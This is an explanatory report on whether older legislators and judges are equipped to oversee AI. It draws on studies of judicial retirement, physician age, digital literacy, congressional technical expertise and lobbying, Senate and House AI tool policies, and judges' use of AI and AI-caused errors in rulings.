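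These interviews show that some powerful legislators have almost no direct experience of AI, and that a legislator in their late seventies can use it daily. They can't show how common either is, because the reporters did not draw a random sample and spoke to only two dozen of the nearly 600 people who sit in Congress or govern a state. If senators used chatbots at the same rates as other Americans their age, about two-thirds of them would not use them at all. Axios's finding would then be unsurprising, even if it seems odd that people writing AI laws don't use AI.

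Some non-users have chosen not to use AI. Tim Kaine, 68, said he had read a lot about AI and trusted his own judgment more. A refusal like his is not evidence that he couldn't learn to use it, though whether legislators need to use a technology to regulate it is a separate question.

### Retirement rules and court performance

There is much better evidence on whether older officials do their existing jobs less well. Between 1947 and 1994, 14 American states introduced mandatory retirement for judges at 70, 72 or 75. Ash and MacLeod compared each state's supreme court in the eight years before its reform with the eight years after, and used the courts of other states to allow for nationwide trends. In simplified form, they estimated

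log(citations) = court effect + year effect + ρ × reform,

where *reform* is 1 in the years after the rule came in and 0 otherwise, so ρ is the proportional change that came with it. This works only if the courts would otherwise have followed parallel trends, and in the years before the reforms they did.

After a reform, the number of times later judges cited a court's opinions with approval rose by about 25 to 30 percent. These citations measure how useful other judges found an opinion, not whether it was right. The courts also wrote more opinions from the same caseload.

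The higher productivity of younger judges explains only part of the rise. The reforms made the average judge three to four years younger. Among judges on the same court in the same year, citations fell by about 1 percent with each year of age, which predicts a gain of around 4 percent. Ash and MacLeod then made a more realistic calculation, using five years at 1.6 percent a year, because the reforms changed the oldest part of the court most and performance falls faster late in life. This predicts a gain of 8 percent, about a third of the effect they estimated. Both estimates are noisy, and the range for the reforms' effect extends down to about 10 percent, so the true gap could be small.

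Ash and MacLeod found some evidence for two other causes. Chief justices could invite retired judges back part-time, and they seem to have chosen the better ones. Judges who served both before and after a reform also performed better once it was in force, and their improvement was about half to two-thirds of the full effect. Older judges therefore appear to have held back their younger colleagues. Ash and MacLeod suggest that younger judges may have been helping older ones with their work, or that courts divided opinions equally and set a pace the slowest judge could manage, but they did not observe either directly.

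This is strong evidence about ageing courts, although states chose when to reform and may have changed in other ways at the same time. It is weak evidence about AI. Ash and MacLeod picked state supreme courts partly because the job had barely changed over the period, so they could study performance without the effects of new technology. A 75-year-old who writes fewer influential opinions may also be slower to learn about language models, but data that ends in 1994 cannot confirm this.

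### Doctors, practice and patients

Medicine does change, so doctors are a closer comparison. In *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US*, Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues (2017) studied 736,537 hospital admissions of patients aged 65 or over, all treated by hospitalists, doctors who work only with inpatients. Hospitalists work in shifts, so a patient's doctor depends largely on the day of arrival, and older doctors did not seem to get sicker patients.

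Within 30 days of admission, 10.8 percent of patients died if their doctor was under 40, and 12.1 percent died if the doctor was 60 or older. If age caused the difference, that would be one extra death for every 77 patients. But among doctors with more than about 200 admissions a year, each extra decade of age went with only 1 percent higher odds of death, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among doctors with few patients, the figure was 19 percent.

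That pattern fits loss of practice better than ageing alone, since busy 65-year-old doctors did about as well as busy 35-year-old ones. But doctors might also take on fewer patients because their skills are slipping. Tsugawa and colleagues couldn't rule out a cohort effect either. Hospital medicine became a specialty only in the 1990s, so many of the older doctors had trained for a different job, and the younger ones may keep their advantage as they age.

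Surgeons show a different pattern. *Age and sex of surgeons and mortality of older surgical patients* (2018) covered 892,187 patients who had one of 20 major emergency or urgent operations. Mortality was slightly lower for older surgeons, falling from 6.6 percent for those under 40 to 6.3 percent for those 60 and over. But a later meta-analysis, *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality*, found 14 percent higher patient mortality for old surgeons than for middle-aged ones. It found no clear difference between old and young surgeons, and the results varied a good deal between the studies it combined. Age seems to have a modest effect on performance in some medical jobs, and practice can outweigh it.

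### What older legislators put in their bills

A legislator's age may affect what they notice more than what they understand. In *An older Congress tends to support more policies that benefit older Americans*, Haydon and Curry examined more than 13,000 bills from 2005 to 2008 and identified 463 on issues particularly important to older people. The makeup of a member's district best predicted who would introduce bills on prominent subjects such as Medicare, but the member's own age mattered more on subjects that got little press, such as elder abuse and nursing home regulation.

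If the same holds for technology, the age of Congress would have mattered most when few voters were asking about AI. Now that AI is in the news every day, older members have the same reason as younger ones to respond. Haydon and Curry did not study technology bills, so this is only a guess, but it suggests that an old legislature is more likely to be slow to take up a new subject than permanently unable to deal with it.

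### Would younger people do better?

Giving AI oversight to "digital natives", people who grew up with computers, may not close the skill gap. In *Digital Natives*, Fraillon (2026) tested whether growing up with computers makes people skilled with them, using three rounds of an international study of eighth-grade pupils. In the seven countries with comparable results for 2013 and 2023, the share of pupils who used computers daily at school rose by an average of 39 percentage points, while the share who reached a basic level of digital literacy fell by 11 points.

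The pupils were good at operating computers, and 94 percent could open a link. But only 24 percent could describe one way to check whether a website was reliable, although 84 percent thought they could judge online information at least moderately well. The tests did not cover chatbots, and results for pupils of about 14 may not apply to junior regulators. Still, growing up with a technology evidently does not teach people to judge the information they get from it, and most of an operational overseer's work is judging output.

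MIT Sloan's *The risk of letting junior professionals teach AI to senior colleagues* describes a study by a team including Katherine Kellogg of MIT. The team interviewed 78 junior consultants in July and August 2023, after they had used GPT-4 on a business problem. The researchers asked them what trouble their use of AI might cause with managers, and how to deal with it. Junior staff looked like natural teachers because they have often taught their seniors new technology successfully.

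Their advice fell short of what AI experts recommended in three ways. They lacked a deep understanding of what the system could do. They wanted to change people's habits rather than the system, for example by training staff to check its answers, while experts would choose a model that linked to its sources. They also thought about the current project rather than the whole firm, while experts would have leaders decide which uses could tolerate errors.

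The Decoder's *Study shows junior staff are not necessarily good AI teachers* points out that much of the juniors' advice was not wrong. They knew roughly what could go wrong with AI, but relied too much on individual judgment to catch it. The study did not ask senior managers for their own advice, so it cannot show that the managers would have done better. It does show that being young and having used GPT-4 did not make someone an expert. Choosing systems and deciding where errors are tolerable are institutional decisions, which consultants with a year or two of experience have rarely made.

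Juniors can still help seniors learn about AI, which is a sounder plan than making the juniors responsible for overseeing it. UC Santa Barbara's *Inverted apprenticeships* describes senior experts learning new technology through junior colleagues, and finds that this works less well when leaders are indecisive about the technology. It recommends rewarding seniors for learning the technology themselves, so that they don't see their juniors as competitors.

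### Scepticism and judgment

Older people often say they are slower to believe AI, which might make them better overseers if it is true. *Generative AI use before medical visits*, a Polish social-media survey, found that among respondents who had used AI for health questions, average trust in it was 4.2 out of 5 for those aged 25 to 34 and 1.8 for those aged 65 or older. But *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* found no significant difference in trust between its younger and older participants.

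Behaviour is just as mixed. In the experiment behind *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, each extra year of age lowered the chance that a participant would rely on advice by 0.36 percentage points, or about 14 points over forty years. Yet *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* cites several earlier experiments in which older adults relied too much on imperfect automation. One suggested reason is working memory, since a person who can't easily keep track of a machine's past errors will find it harder to know when to doubt it. The same paper notes that older people express more negative opinions of self-driving cars, so people can apparently distrust a machine in general and still miss its mistakes.

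Knowledge of the field seems to protect against AI errors better than age does. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay participants on decisions about teaching. When participants saw only the AI's verdict and it was wrong, tutors did better than the lay group but still answered wrongly 66 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent.

Expertise can also make people stubborn. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that dermatologists who were right at first kept their answer in 86 percent of the cases where the AI disagreed. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in only 10 percent of cases. An overseer who almost never changes their mind will reject an AI's good advice along with the bad.

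Older overseers may also have the advantage of independence. A judge in a final post, for example, has no promotion to seek or future employer to please. The research on age and reliance can't show how much this independence helps, because it tested people with no career at stake.

### The case for and against age limits

Munger observes that the US Constitution sets minimum ages for Congress but no maximum, and that no procedure exists for deciding when a conscious, healthy-looking member can no longer do the job. An age limit would solve that problem without anyone having to tell a colleague they are failing. Ash and MacLeod, whose results support age limits for judges more directly, favour proposals to set one for federal judges, which would probably need a constitutional amendment. In medicine, *Can a doctor be too old to practice medicine?* similarly warns that cognitive decline may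 make it harder for older doctors to absorb new treatments and technologies.

Opponents of age limits argue that age is a crude measure of how well someone does the job. A limit would remove busy older doctors whose patients do as well as anyone's, and if set at 60, it would cover nearly 300,000 licensed American doctors. Tsugawa and colleagues suggest continually assessing outcomes instead, which would also identify a failing doctor of 45. Ash and MacLeod themselves do not call mandatory retirement the best rule. They suggest that term limits might be a reasonable substitute, and doubt that a retirement age New York set in 1869 could still be right. In 2016 Pennsylvania's voters raised the retirement age for judges from 70 to 75.

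An age limit would be a poor remedy for ignorance of AI, even judging by Axios's own examples. Otterbein and colleagues named eleven politicians who avoided AI, had barely used it or weren't sure. Mandatory retirement at 75 would remove five of them and keep the other six, including Beshear and Johnson. It would also remove two of the three older members who use AI often, including Beyer, who has a master's degree in machine learning.

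## What do legislators know about AI, and who tells them?

Few members of Congress will follow Don Beyer in pursuing a degree in machine learning. They vote on subjects ranging from farm subsidies to nuclear waste, and they rely on other people for the facts about most of them. This is borrowed expertise, meaning technical knowledge that an overseer gets from staff, advisers, appointed experts or outside evaluators. A legislator of any age may be badly informed about AI because their sources are poor.

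### How technical knowledge reaches a vote

For *Building a 21st Century Congress*, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center asked more than 140 people, including former members, staff, scientists and lobbyists, how Congress learns about science and technology. Members can turn to the aides in their own offices. Committee staff evaluate technical claims, find outside experts and make decisions about legislation. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), the research arm of Congress, quickly compiles existing research and the history of earlier bills. Federal agency officials know the technical detail best, and staff often consult them before drafting legislation. Lobbyists argue for their clients but also train staff on the technology. Fellows, often scientists or engineers working in Congress temporarily, explain technical material and warn when an idea is unrealistic.

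Some congressional aides start working on AI with little direction or experience. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes aides who come to him because their boss wants "to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. In Tews's *Can Congress Use AI?* (2026), Aubrey Wilson, who trains congressional staff for the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation, says many staffers had still never logged on to ChatGPT or written a prompt. She blames full calendars, not unwillingness. If she is right, staffers lack time and exposure, and hiring younger aides would not fix that.

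Lawyers in the House's Office of the Legislative Counsel turn ideas into legal text. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* mentions a 72 percent rise in requests during the first 60 days of the current Congress, but over 13 months requests rose by only 5.7 percent, to 23,239. Warren Burke, who heads the office, expects AI to add to the work. Drafts from outside, whether written by a person or a computer, often take his lawyers much longer to revise.

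Congress also employs fewer people to do this work than it once did. Sources measure the decline from different years, so their figures look inconsistent. The table combines figures from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, with those that New Jersey's chief AI strategist gave a House subcommittee (Noveck, in *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*).

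| Staff | From | To | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRS, Government Accountability Office (GAO) and Congressional Budget Office together | Mid-1970s | Mid-2020s | Down 45% | Noveck |
| All committees | 1980 | Mid-2020s | Down about 40% | Noveck |
| GAO | 1994 | 2015 | Down nearly 35% | Brennan Center |
| CRS | 1994 | 2015 | Down more than 27% | Brennan Center |
| House science committee | 1994 | 2016 | Down nearly 45% | Brennan Center |
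| GAO's technology team | 2019 | August 2023 | Up from 49 to 157 people | Brennan Center |

The year 1994 is a common baseline because Congress cut its own budget soon afterwards. These figures are headcounts, so they don't show how much technical knowledge Congress lost. Most of GAO's staff audit government programs, so its overall decline has little bearing on AI, and its technology team has grown. The loss at the science committee is more relevant. CRS also stopped lending its experts to committees.

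Legislators have needed more technical knowledge since 2024, when the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision reduced how much judges defer to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Congress now has more reason to write technical details into laws itself instead of leaving them to an agency's specialists.

The Brennan Center cites a "virtual" border fence as an example of what can happen when Congress lacks expertise. Between 2005 and 2011, Congress spent nearly $1 billion on the fence, a system of sensors, radars and cameras that Boeing built and that did not work properly. Signs of trouble were visible by 2007, the year Boeing testified that the fence would use "proven technology", and Congress seems to have taken Boeing's word. More staff might have caught the problem, but this is a single case chosen by advocates of more staff, so it can't show how often that would happen.

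In a 2016 survey, 81 percent of senior congressional staffers called access to good nonpartisan expertise very important, but only 24 percent were very satisfied with what they had. Harvard researchers concluded that Congress receives more information than it can absorb, and that much of it is biased, too dense or unclear about what to do. More reports on AI would not help aides who have no time to compare them.

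### How honest advice can bias a law

Companies help to fill this gap by lobbying and by sponsoring briefings on AI for Congress. Transformer reports that in 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI a combined $6 million. These sums cover every subject the companies lobby on, not only AI. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) reports that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress.

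These briefings can distort a law without anyone lying. Suppose ten facts bear on a proposed safety rule, five in favor and five against. A company's engineers know exactly what the rule would cost them, so they present the five facts against it and, trying to be fair, one in favor. If nobody pays for a briefing on the other four, the legislator hears six true statements, five of which count against the rule. Checking each statement would not reveal the bias, which comes from the four missing facts. A technically skilled aide would also miss it unless they knew enough to ask about those facts.

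Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, therefore wants Congress to have a broker to help legislators "understand what they're not being told". Hammond cites Nvidia, which has plenty of chip experts but earns money from the chip sales that Congress may restrict.

Industry can also push for regulation. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, describes an example from Idaho. In 2019 Idaho became the first state to legislate on the use of AI in pretrial risk assessment, which helps courts decide whom to release before trial. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, was central to drafting and amending the bill. Its members lose business when courts release people without bail.

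The coalition's director argued that the public should be able to see inside "black box technology", a sound argument that also served the coalition's interests. A representative of Idaho's criminal defense lawyers answered that the existing bail system was unfair and the bill would obstruct its reform. The legislature unanimously passed a version that required openness but no longer required proof that the tools were free from bias.

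The mix of witnesses can vary a lot between bills. When Colorado debated AI in insurance pricing in 2021, ten insurance associations sought to block or weaken the bill and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. A year later, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition, only two industry witnesses opposed it, and Republicans split. Jacobson and her co-authors studied only four laws, so they can't show that the academics changed any votes.

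Fellowships put technical people in Congress, where they work for a member rather than a company. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places emerging technology experts in Congress and federal agencies. Hammond's think tank trains conservative staff and co-sponsors a network for senior policymakers, with trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

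Critics say that such fellowships too often have links to the technology industry. An honest fellow can still pass on a bias, because they will call the experts they already know and notice the problems their old colleagues worried about. A fellow who hopes to return to industry may also avoid offending companies there. Funders with other concerns would bias the advice in other ways. For example, a program paid for by people who fear an AI catastrophe might send Congress fellows who think less about hiring discrimination. Kosar thinks fellowships do more good than harm, but he asks why Congress relies on private money for talent that it "can just hire".

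### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had a broker like the one Kosar wants. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which began work in 1974. Committee heads requested studies, which a politically balanced board of a dozen legislators had to approve. OTA staff then worked with panels of experts from industry, universities and elsewhere. Committees received the full reports, and every member of Congress could read a summary.

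The panels included people with opposing interests, who could point out facts that a draft had left out. OTA produced about 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of lie detectors. It also did smaller jobs. During the Clean Air Act debates of the 1980s and 1990s, its staff provided committees with modelling of what different provisions would do.

OTA closed in 1995, after Republicans won control of Congress on a promise of smaller government and Newt Gingrich became Speaker of the House. But Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who had served on its board, called it "one of the few truly neutral sources of information". By 1995 it cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money, which is slightly less than the four AI companies above spent on lobbying in 2025.

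A revived OTA would have trouble keeping up with AI. Its quick answers would still be useful, but an in-depth study that took 18 months would describe systems several generations old. Such a study would have to focus on issues that change slowly, such as who should be liable for an AI system's mistakes, and leave the latest capabilities to short updates.

GAO set up its Science, Technology Assessment and Analytics team in 2019 to take over OTA's mission. By 2022 the team had produced 46 assessments and short explainers, about 12 to 15 a year, compared with OTA's average of about 33. The comparison is rough because the documents vary in length. The team has no counterpart to OTA's board, which gave legislators of both parties a stake in the work. Kosar calls the team "better than nothing".

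### Germany and Brazil

Germany kept its own version of OTA, which a research institute in Karlsruhe runs for the national parliament, the Bundestag. According to Transformer, the office's survival is why Germany was among the first countries to publish a parliamentary study of generative AI, six months after ChatGPT's release. A standing office can start work on a new subject without first finding funding and staff. The early study gave members a chance to be well informed, but it doesn't show that they read it or wrote better laws.

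Brazil relies more on software and the public. Staff use Ulysses, an AI platform for legislative work, to analyse bills, find relevant experts and spot conflicting amendments. The Senate also lets citizens submit questions for witnesses at hearings. In 2024 it received 69,000 questions for 440 hearings, and senators responded to roughly 90 percent of them, according to Noveck. Staff invite people with relevant experience, such as teachers or farmers, to take part, which raises participation three- to fourfold.

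This could bring out facts that no lobbyist has a reason to mention. It helps less when two experts disagree about whether a safety test works, because somebody must still decide who is right. Noveck's figures measure participation, and she advocates such systems. Congress could copy Brazil's hearings cheaply, but it would need something closer to Germany's office to assess the answers.

### Proposals for a new office

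Zach Graves, a colleague of Hammond's who has long argued for reviving OTA, estimates that an equivalent would now cost about $100 million a year. The Harvard researchers also want a new support agency that would offer members several policy options instead of a single recommendation. The Brennan Center would build on GAO's team and add a hub to screen outside experts for conflicts of interest and connect them with members. It cites research in which even the most ideological staffers trusted the support agencies twice as much as outside sources that shared their views.

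POPVOX Foundation has a much smaller plan. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson asks for $1 million to set up a Congressional Capacity and Technology Office with six staff. They would hold office hours for questions and train House members and aides to use approved AI tools. The office would help aides who have never written a prompt, but it would not check companies' claims about their models, something the Office of Technology Assessment might have done.

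Politics is a much bigger obstacle than money. Kosar points out that Congress can fund its support agencies at any level it likes, but voters tend to think it already has too many staff. Before the November 2026 elections, House Democrats were preparing a select committee on AI with subpoena power, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. It could demand documents that companies leave out of their briefings, but it would need the support of Democrats on the committees that already oversee AI, who might not want to share the job.

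### What legislators say in surveys

Surveys provide more information about legislators' opinions on AI than about their knowledge of it. In March 2026, 40 members of the Ohio legislature answered a six-question poll about using AI and making policy for it. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* reports that a majority used AI in their legislative work, but 38 percent were undecided about whether government should use it more, and 39 percent about whether students should use it for schoolwork.

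Among the Democrats, 73 percent wanted federal regulation and 7 percent wanted state regulation. Among the Republicans, 28 percent wanted federal regulation and 40 percent wanted state regulation. These percentages match a group of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so one Democrat's answer would shift a Democratic percentage by almost seven points. The poll shows that a legislator can use AI regularly and still not know how to regulate it. Being undecided could reflect ignorance or be a sensible response to a hard question.

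In the larger and older survey, from December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues invited 7,355 state legislators to answer questions about AI, and 129 offices in 44 states did. The response rate was about 2 percent, and legislators interested in AI were probably more likely to reply. The sample resembled state legislators as a whole in sex and time in office, but 65 percent were Republicans, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators.

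Nearly a year before ChatGPT, 65 percent of the legislators surveyed said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties disagreed more about whom to take advice from, with Republicans ranking private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did. On specific questions about ethics or security, both parties were about equally willing to hear from academics.

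Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support increasing the government's expertise in AI. A party that trusts companies more and wants less in-house expertise will depend more on what companies choose to tell it. Republicans' lower support may reflect a reasoned preference for smaller government, which a course on AI probably wouldn't change.

### Which AI tools Congress may use

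Reports in 2026 seemed to conflict over which AI tools the Senate permits. In March, The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* described a memo that allowed three chatbots. In September, Here & Now's *Congress wants to regulate AI. But lawmakers can barely use it* said senators were barred from "all but the most basic AI tools".

404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use* prints in full a memo that approves Microsoft Copilot Chat, Google's Gemini Chat and ChatGPT Enterprise for work with Senate data. Earlier rules had allowed chatbots only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. But the Senate had not authorised more advanced tools, including agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own,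 according to McDaniel (2026) in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, a report for NPR. As of September 2026, Senate offices could use the three chatbots but no agents for official work, while the House also allowed Claude.

It is less clear that a written rule bans agents. *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned* (Chen, 2026) quotes a rule that platforms cannot independently access Senate drives, email or Teams chats. But the wording closely resembles the March memo's description of how Copilot works, so it may not be a general rule. This is hard to check because the Senate's AI policy isn't public. In any case, the memo concerns Senate data, and nothing in it stops a senator from trying an agent at home.

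The House has moved faster, buying 6,000 Copilot licenses in 2025. About half were in use when The Washington Post examined the program in *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. House guidance forbids staff to give chatbots constituents' personal details or to let AI finalise legislation. Most staffers the newspaper interviewed said they did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case of enforcement.

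One aide said his subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions. A chatbot from a company that Congress may regulate could therefore influence which witnesses Congress hears from. Members can limit this risk without banning the tools. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office, for example, requires AI training, forbids staff to use AI to generate final products such as speeches, and conducts unannounced checks.

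### Two tests of AI in Congress

CRS has a backlog of thousands of bills without summaries, and it spent two years testing whether AI could help. It tried six models on about 1,000 bills. In June 2026, CRS director Karen Donfried testified that fewer than 3 percent of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026). She asked for $1.6 million a year for better models and five technical staff. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026) reports that the Library of Congress separately requested $5.4 million in March for an AI platform that would serve CRS.

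The 3 percent figure combines results from six models over two years in which AI improved quickly, so it cannot show how well the newest would do. It also depends on CRS's standard. Wilson argues that CRS wants "100 percent accuracy or nothing", which no AI system can provide. A more useful test would compare AI drafts with first drafts by people and measure how long an analyst needs to correct each. If correcting a flawed AI draft takes ten minutes and writing one takes an hour, AI would save time even if every draft failed CRS's standard.

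Representative Julie Johnson took the result as a warning to policymakers against a "false sense of security" about AI's accuracy. That is good advice, but members who remember only the 3 percent could also underestimate AI. They cannot tell how far the result applies unless they know something about how CRS ran the test.

The other test uses members' own documents. For *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran the Congressional Record and the text of every bill since January 2023 through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It classed 25 percent of the documents from the latest three months as AI-generated. Most of these were probably not legislative argument. Pangram classed 26 percent of "extensions of remarks", a section full of congratulations and commendations, as largely AI-written, but only 3 percent of floor speeches.

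The lower figure is less certain. If the detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of human writing, about a third of the flagged speeches would be mistakes, but only about 3 percent of the flagged extensions of remarks. Pangram's makers emphasise avoiding such errors, though one reader of Decker's analysis doubted that the detector avoids them all. Decker calls the work a first pass. After discovering a statistical error, he withdrew a finding that staffers carry AI habits between offices.

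He found that bills had not changed in substance or increased in number. A reader from POPVOX Foundation replied that counting bills misses effects on oversight, the quality of legislation and help for constituents. The analysis also can't show who used the AI. A 22-year-old press secretary told The Washington Post that AI saves her three or four hours a week, while the congressman she works for doesn't use it. An office can therefore produce AI-written text without its member learning anything about AI.

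### Must legislators use AI to regulate it?

Some members of Congress think personal use of AI is essential. One House Democrat told Otterbein and colleagues that anyone overseeing AI "has to be someone who's a regular user". Rob Flaherty, a Democratic strategist, argued that politicians need to understand what AI can do before they can decide what to do about it. Senator Jim Banks made the milder claim that experience helps.

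Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he didn't think he had ever used AI. He later said in a statement that nobody needs "to do drugs like heroin to know they should be regulated". Senator Tim Kaine, who has read a lot about AI, also thinks he can legislate on it without using it.

Pallone is right that legislators don't generally need to use a technology to make rules for it. Most legislators who vote on aircraft safety have never flown a plane. Using a chatbot also reveals little about many of the things a law might cover. A senator who asks ChatGPT to summarize a bill will not learn whether a model could help someone make a weapon, how a company tests models it has not released, or whether a hiring program discriminates, which takes results from thousands of applicants to determine.

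But the comparison with heroin also helps the critics. Legislators can regulate drugs without taking them because doctors and public health agencies have studied the effects for decades. The evidence on AI is newer, and companies hold much of it. Legislators who don't use AI depend on a limited network of staff, agencies and lobbyists to keep them up to date.

The only use of AI Kaine knew was a tool that summarises email chains, which he said often gets them wrong. Someone who judged AI by that tool would badly underestimate what the best systems could do in 2026. Spending an hour with a better system would correct that impression and cost less than setting up a new agency.

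The critics go too far when they treat regular use as proof of understanding. Most people use chatbots for easy tasks, and an answer can sound right to someone who doesn't know the subject. The Ohio legislators had experience with AI, but many were still unsure about policy. Senators who use only approved tools also won't see an agent at work, although agents are central to the current safety debate.

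Legislators need an accurate idea of what AI can do now, and someone they trust who can test a company's claims. Using AI themselves helps them understand what it can do, but does little to meet their need for a trusted tester. A member who prefers not to use AI could watch an aide give the best available system ten tasks from the member's own work, including some it is likely to fail, and repeat this every few months. At present, a Senate aide would have to use an agent outside the Senate's official systems and without any Senate data.

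## Can judges test evidence produced by a machine?

A legislator who doubts a company's claims about AI can call another witness or wait for a better study, but a trial judge usually has to decide on the evidence the two sides bring to court. Machines now produce some of that evidence, such as a facial recognition match or a list of a suspect's closest contacts that a program works out from a phone. What a judge needs to know about AI depends first on what the law requires judges to do with this evidence.

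### The judge as gatekeeper

In American federal courts, the judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert's evidence at all. The Supreme Court set out this duty in 1993 in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, in which two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects. Many courts had until then admitted scientific evidence if specialists generally accepted the method behind it. The Supreme Court held that Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert testimony, requires judges to check for themselves that the method is reliable. It suggested some questions to ask:

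- Can anyone test the method, and has anyone done so?
- Have other scientists reviewed it, and has a journal published it?
- How often does it go wrong, and do any standards control its use?
- Do specialists in the field generally accept it?

The Court extended the duty to technical evidence in 1999. A 2023 amendment spelled out that whoever offers the evidence must show that it probably meets the standard, because many courts had been leaving that question to the jury.

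These questions work well for AI. Suppose a facial recognition program wrongly matches two people once in every 10,000 comparisons. A false match is unlikely if the police compare a robber's photo with one suspect's, but they should expect about 100 false matches if they search a database of a million faces. A judge who knows to ask for the error rate and the size of the database can tell these cases apart without knowing how the program works.

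Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part from *Daubert*, doubted that judges could do the job. He wrote that he was "at a loss" to know what the majority meant by "falsifiability", its term for whether evidence could prove a theory wrong, and suspected some other federal judges would be too.

Sophia Gatowski and colleagues studied a related question, how well judges can assess scientific evidence, in *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), a survey of 400 American state trial judges. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers for such evidence. Most could explain peer review and general acceptance, which let a judge rely on the opinion of scientists. But only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and about as few understood error rates, both of which require a judge to examine the method.

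The survey is now 25 years old, and a judge who can't define falsifiability in an interview may still ask sensible questions after reading both sides' briefs. But the results are evidence against age as the main explanation, because if about 95 percent of judges couldn't explain a criterion, most of the younger ones couldn't either. Lack of exposure to statistics is a better explanation, since lawyers can go through law school and a long career without studying it.

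### How many judges use AI

There is more recent evidence on whether judges use AI than on whether they can test it. In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a short survey to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active judges in four types of federal court and received 112 replies (*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 2026).

| Type of judge | Sampled | Replied | Response rate |
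|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 92 | 31 | 33.7% |
| Magistrate | 177 | 32 | 18.1% |
| District | 182 | 43 | 23.6% |
| Court of appeals | 51 | 6 | 11.8% |

Of the judges who replied, 61.6 percent had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4 percent did so weekly or daily. They preferred tools built into legal research services such as Westlaw to general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Court administrators had not offered AI training to 45.5 percent of respondents, and another 15.7 percent weren't sure whether it had been offered. Three-quarters of the judges who were offered training attended, or about 29 percent of all respondents, so most judges seem willing to learn.

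Chance alone could move the 61.6 percent figure by about nine points in either direction. Non-response is a bigger problem. The share for the whole sample could be anywhere from 14 percent, if none of the 390 judges who didn't reply had used AI, to 91 percent, if all of them had. Both extremes are unlikely, but judges interested in AI may well have been more likely to reply. Jaitley and colleagues describe the six replies from appeals judges as anecdotal.

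The survey also left out district and appeals judges on senior status, a form of semi-retirement in which many older judges still hear cases. It therefore provides little evidence about the oldest judges, the group people worry about most.

*Judicial use of generative AI*, from the National Center for State Courts (a nonprofit that supports American courts), draws on 13 interviews held in late 2025 with early adopters of AI in ten states. They used AI in different ways, mainly to save time, but all insisted that judges must remain "the deciders". The risks they mentioned included invented cases, breaches of privacy, and young lawyers never learning skills that older lawyers gained by doing the work. Thirteen early adopters shouldn't be taken as typical, but their caution suggests that judges who use AI don't necessarily trust it blindly.

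Training is scarce elsewhere too. In 2024 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, reported on a survey of 563 judges, prosecutors, lawyers and other legal staff in 96 countries. It found that 44 percent had used AI tools for work, but only 9 percent said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided AI training. The respondents were volunteers and not all were judges, so the figures can't be compared directly with the American ones.

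Without common standards, courts have had to work out their own policies. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and one of Jaitley's co-authors, said in MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* that the federal system in effect has 94 independent IT departments, one for each judicial district. Among the judges who answered the survey, about a third let their staff use AI, a fifth banned it, and nearly a quarter had no official policy.

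### AI errors in judges' own rulings

Several American judges have issued rulings that contained errors of the sort AI makes. According to ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*, federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out invented quotations, allegations nobody had made, and misstated case outcomes. An appeals court in Georgia overturned a divorce decree because the trial judge's order relied on cases that did not exist. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge who helped write guidelines on AI for other judges, says courts can punish lawyers for such mistakes, but a judge's mistakes become law.

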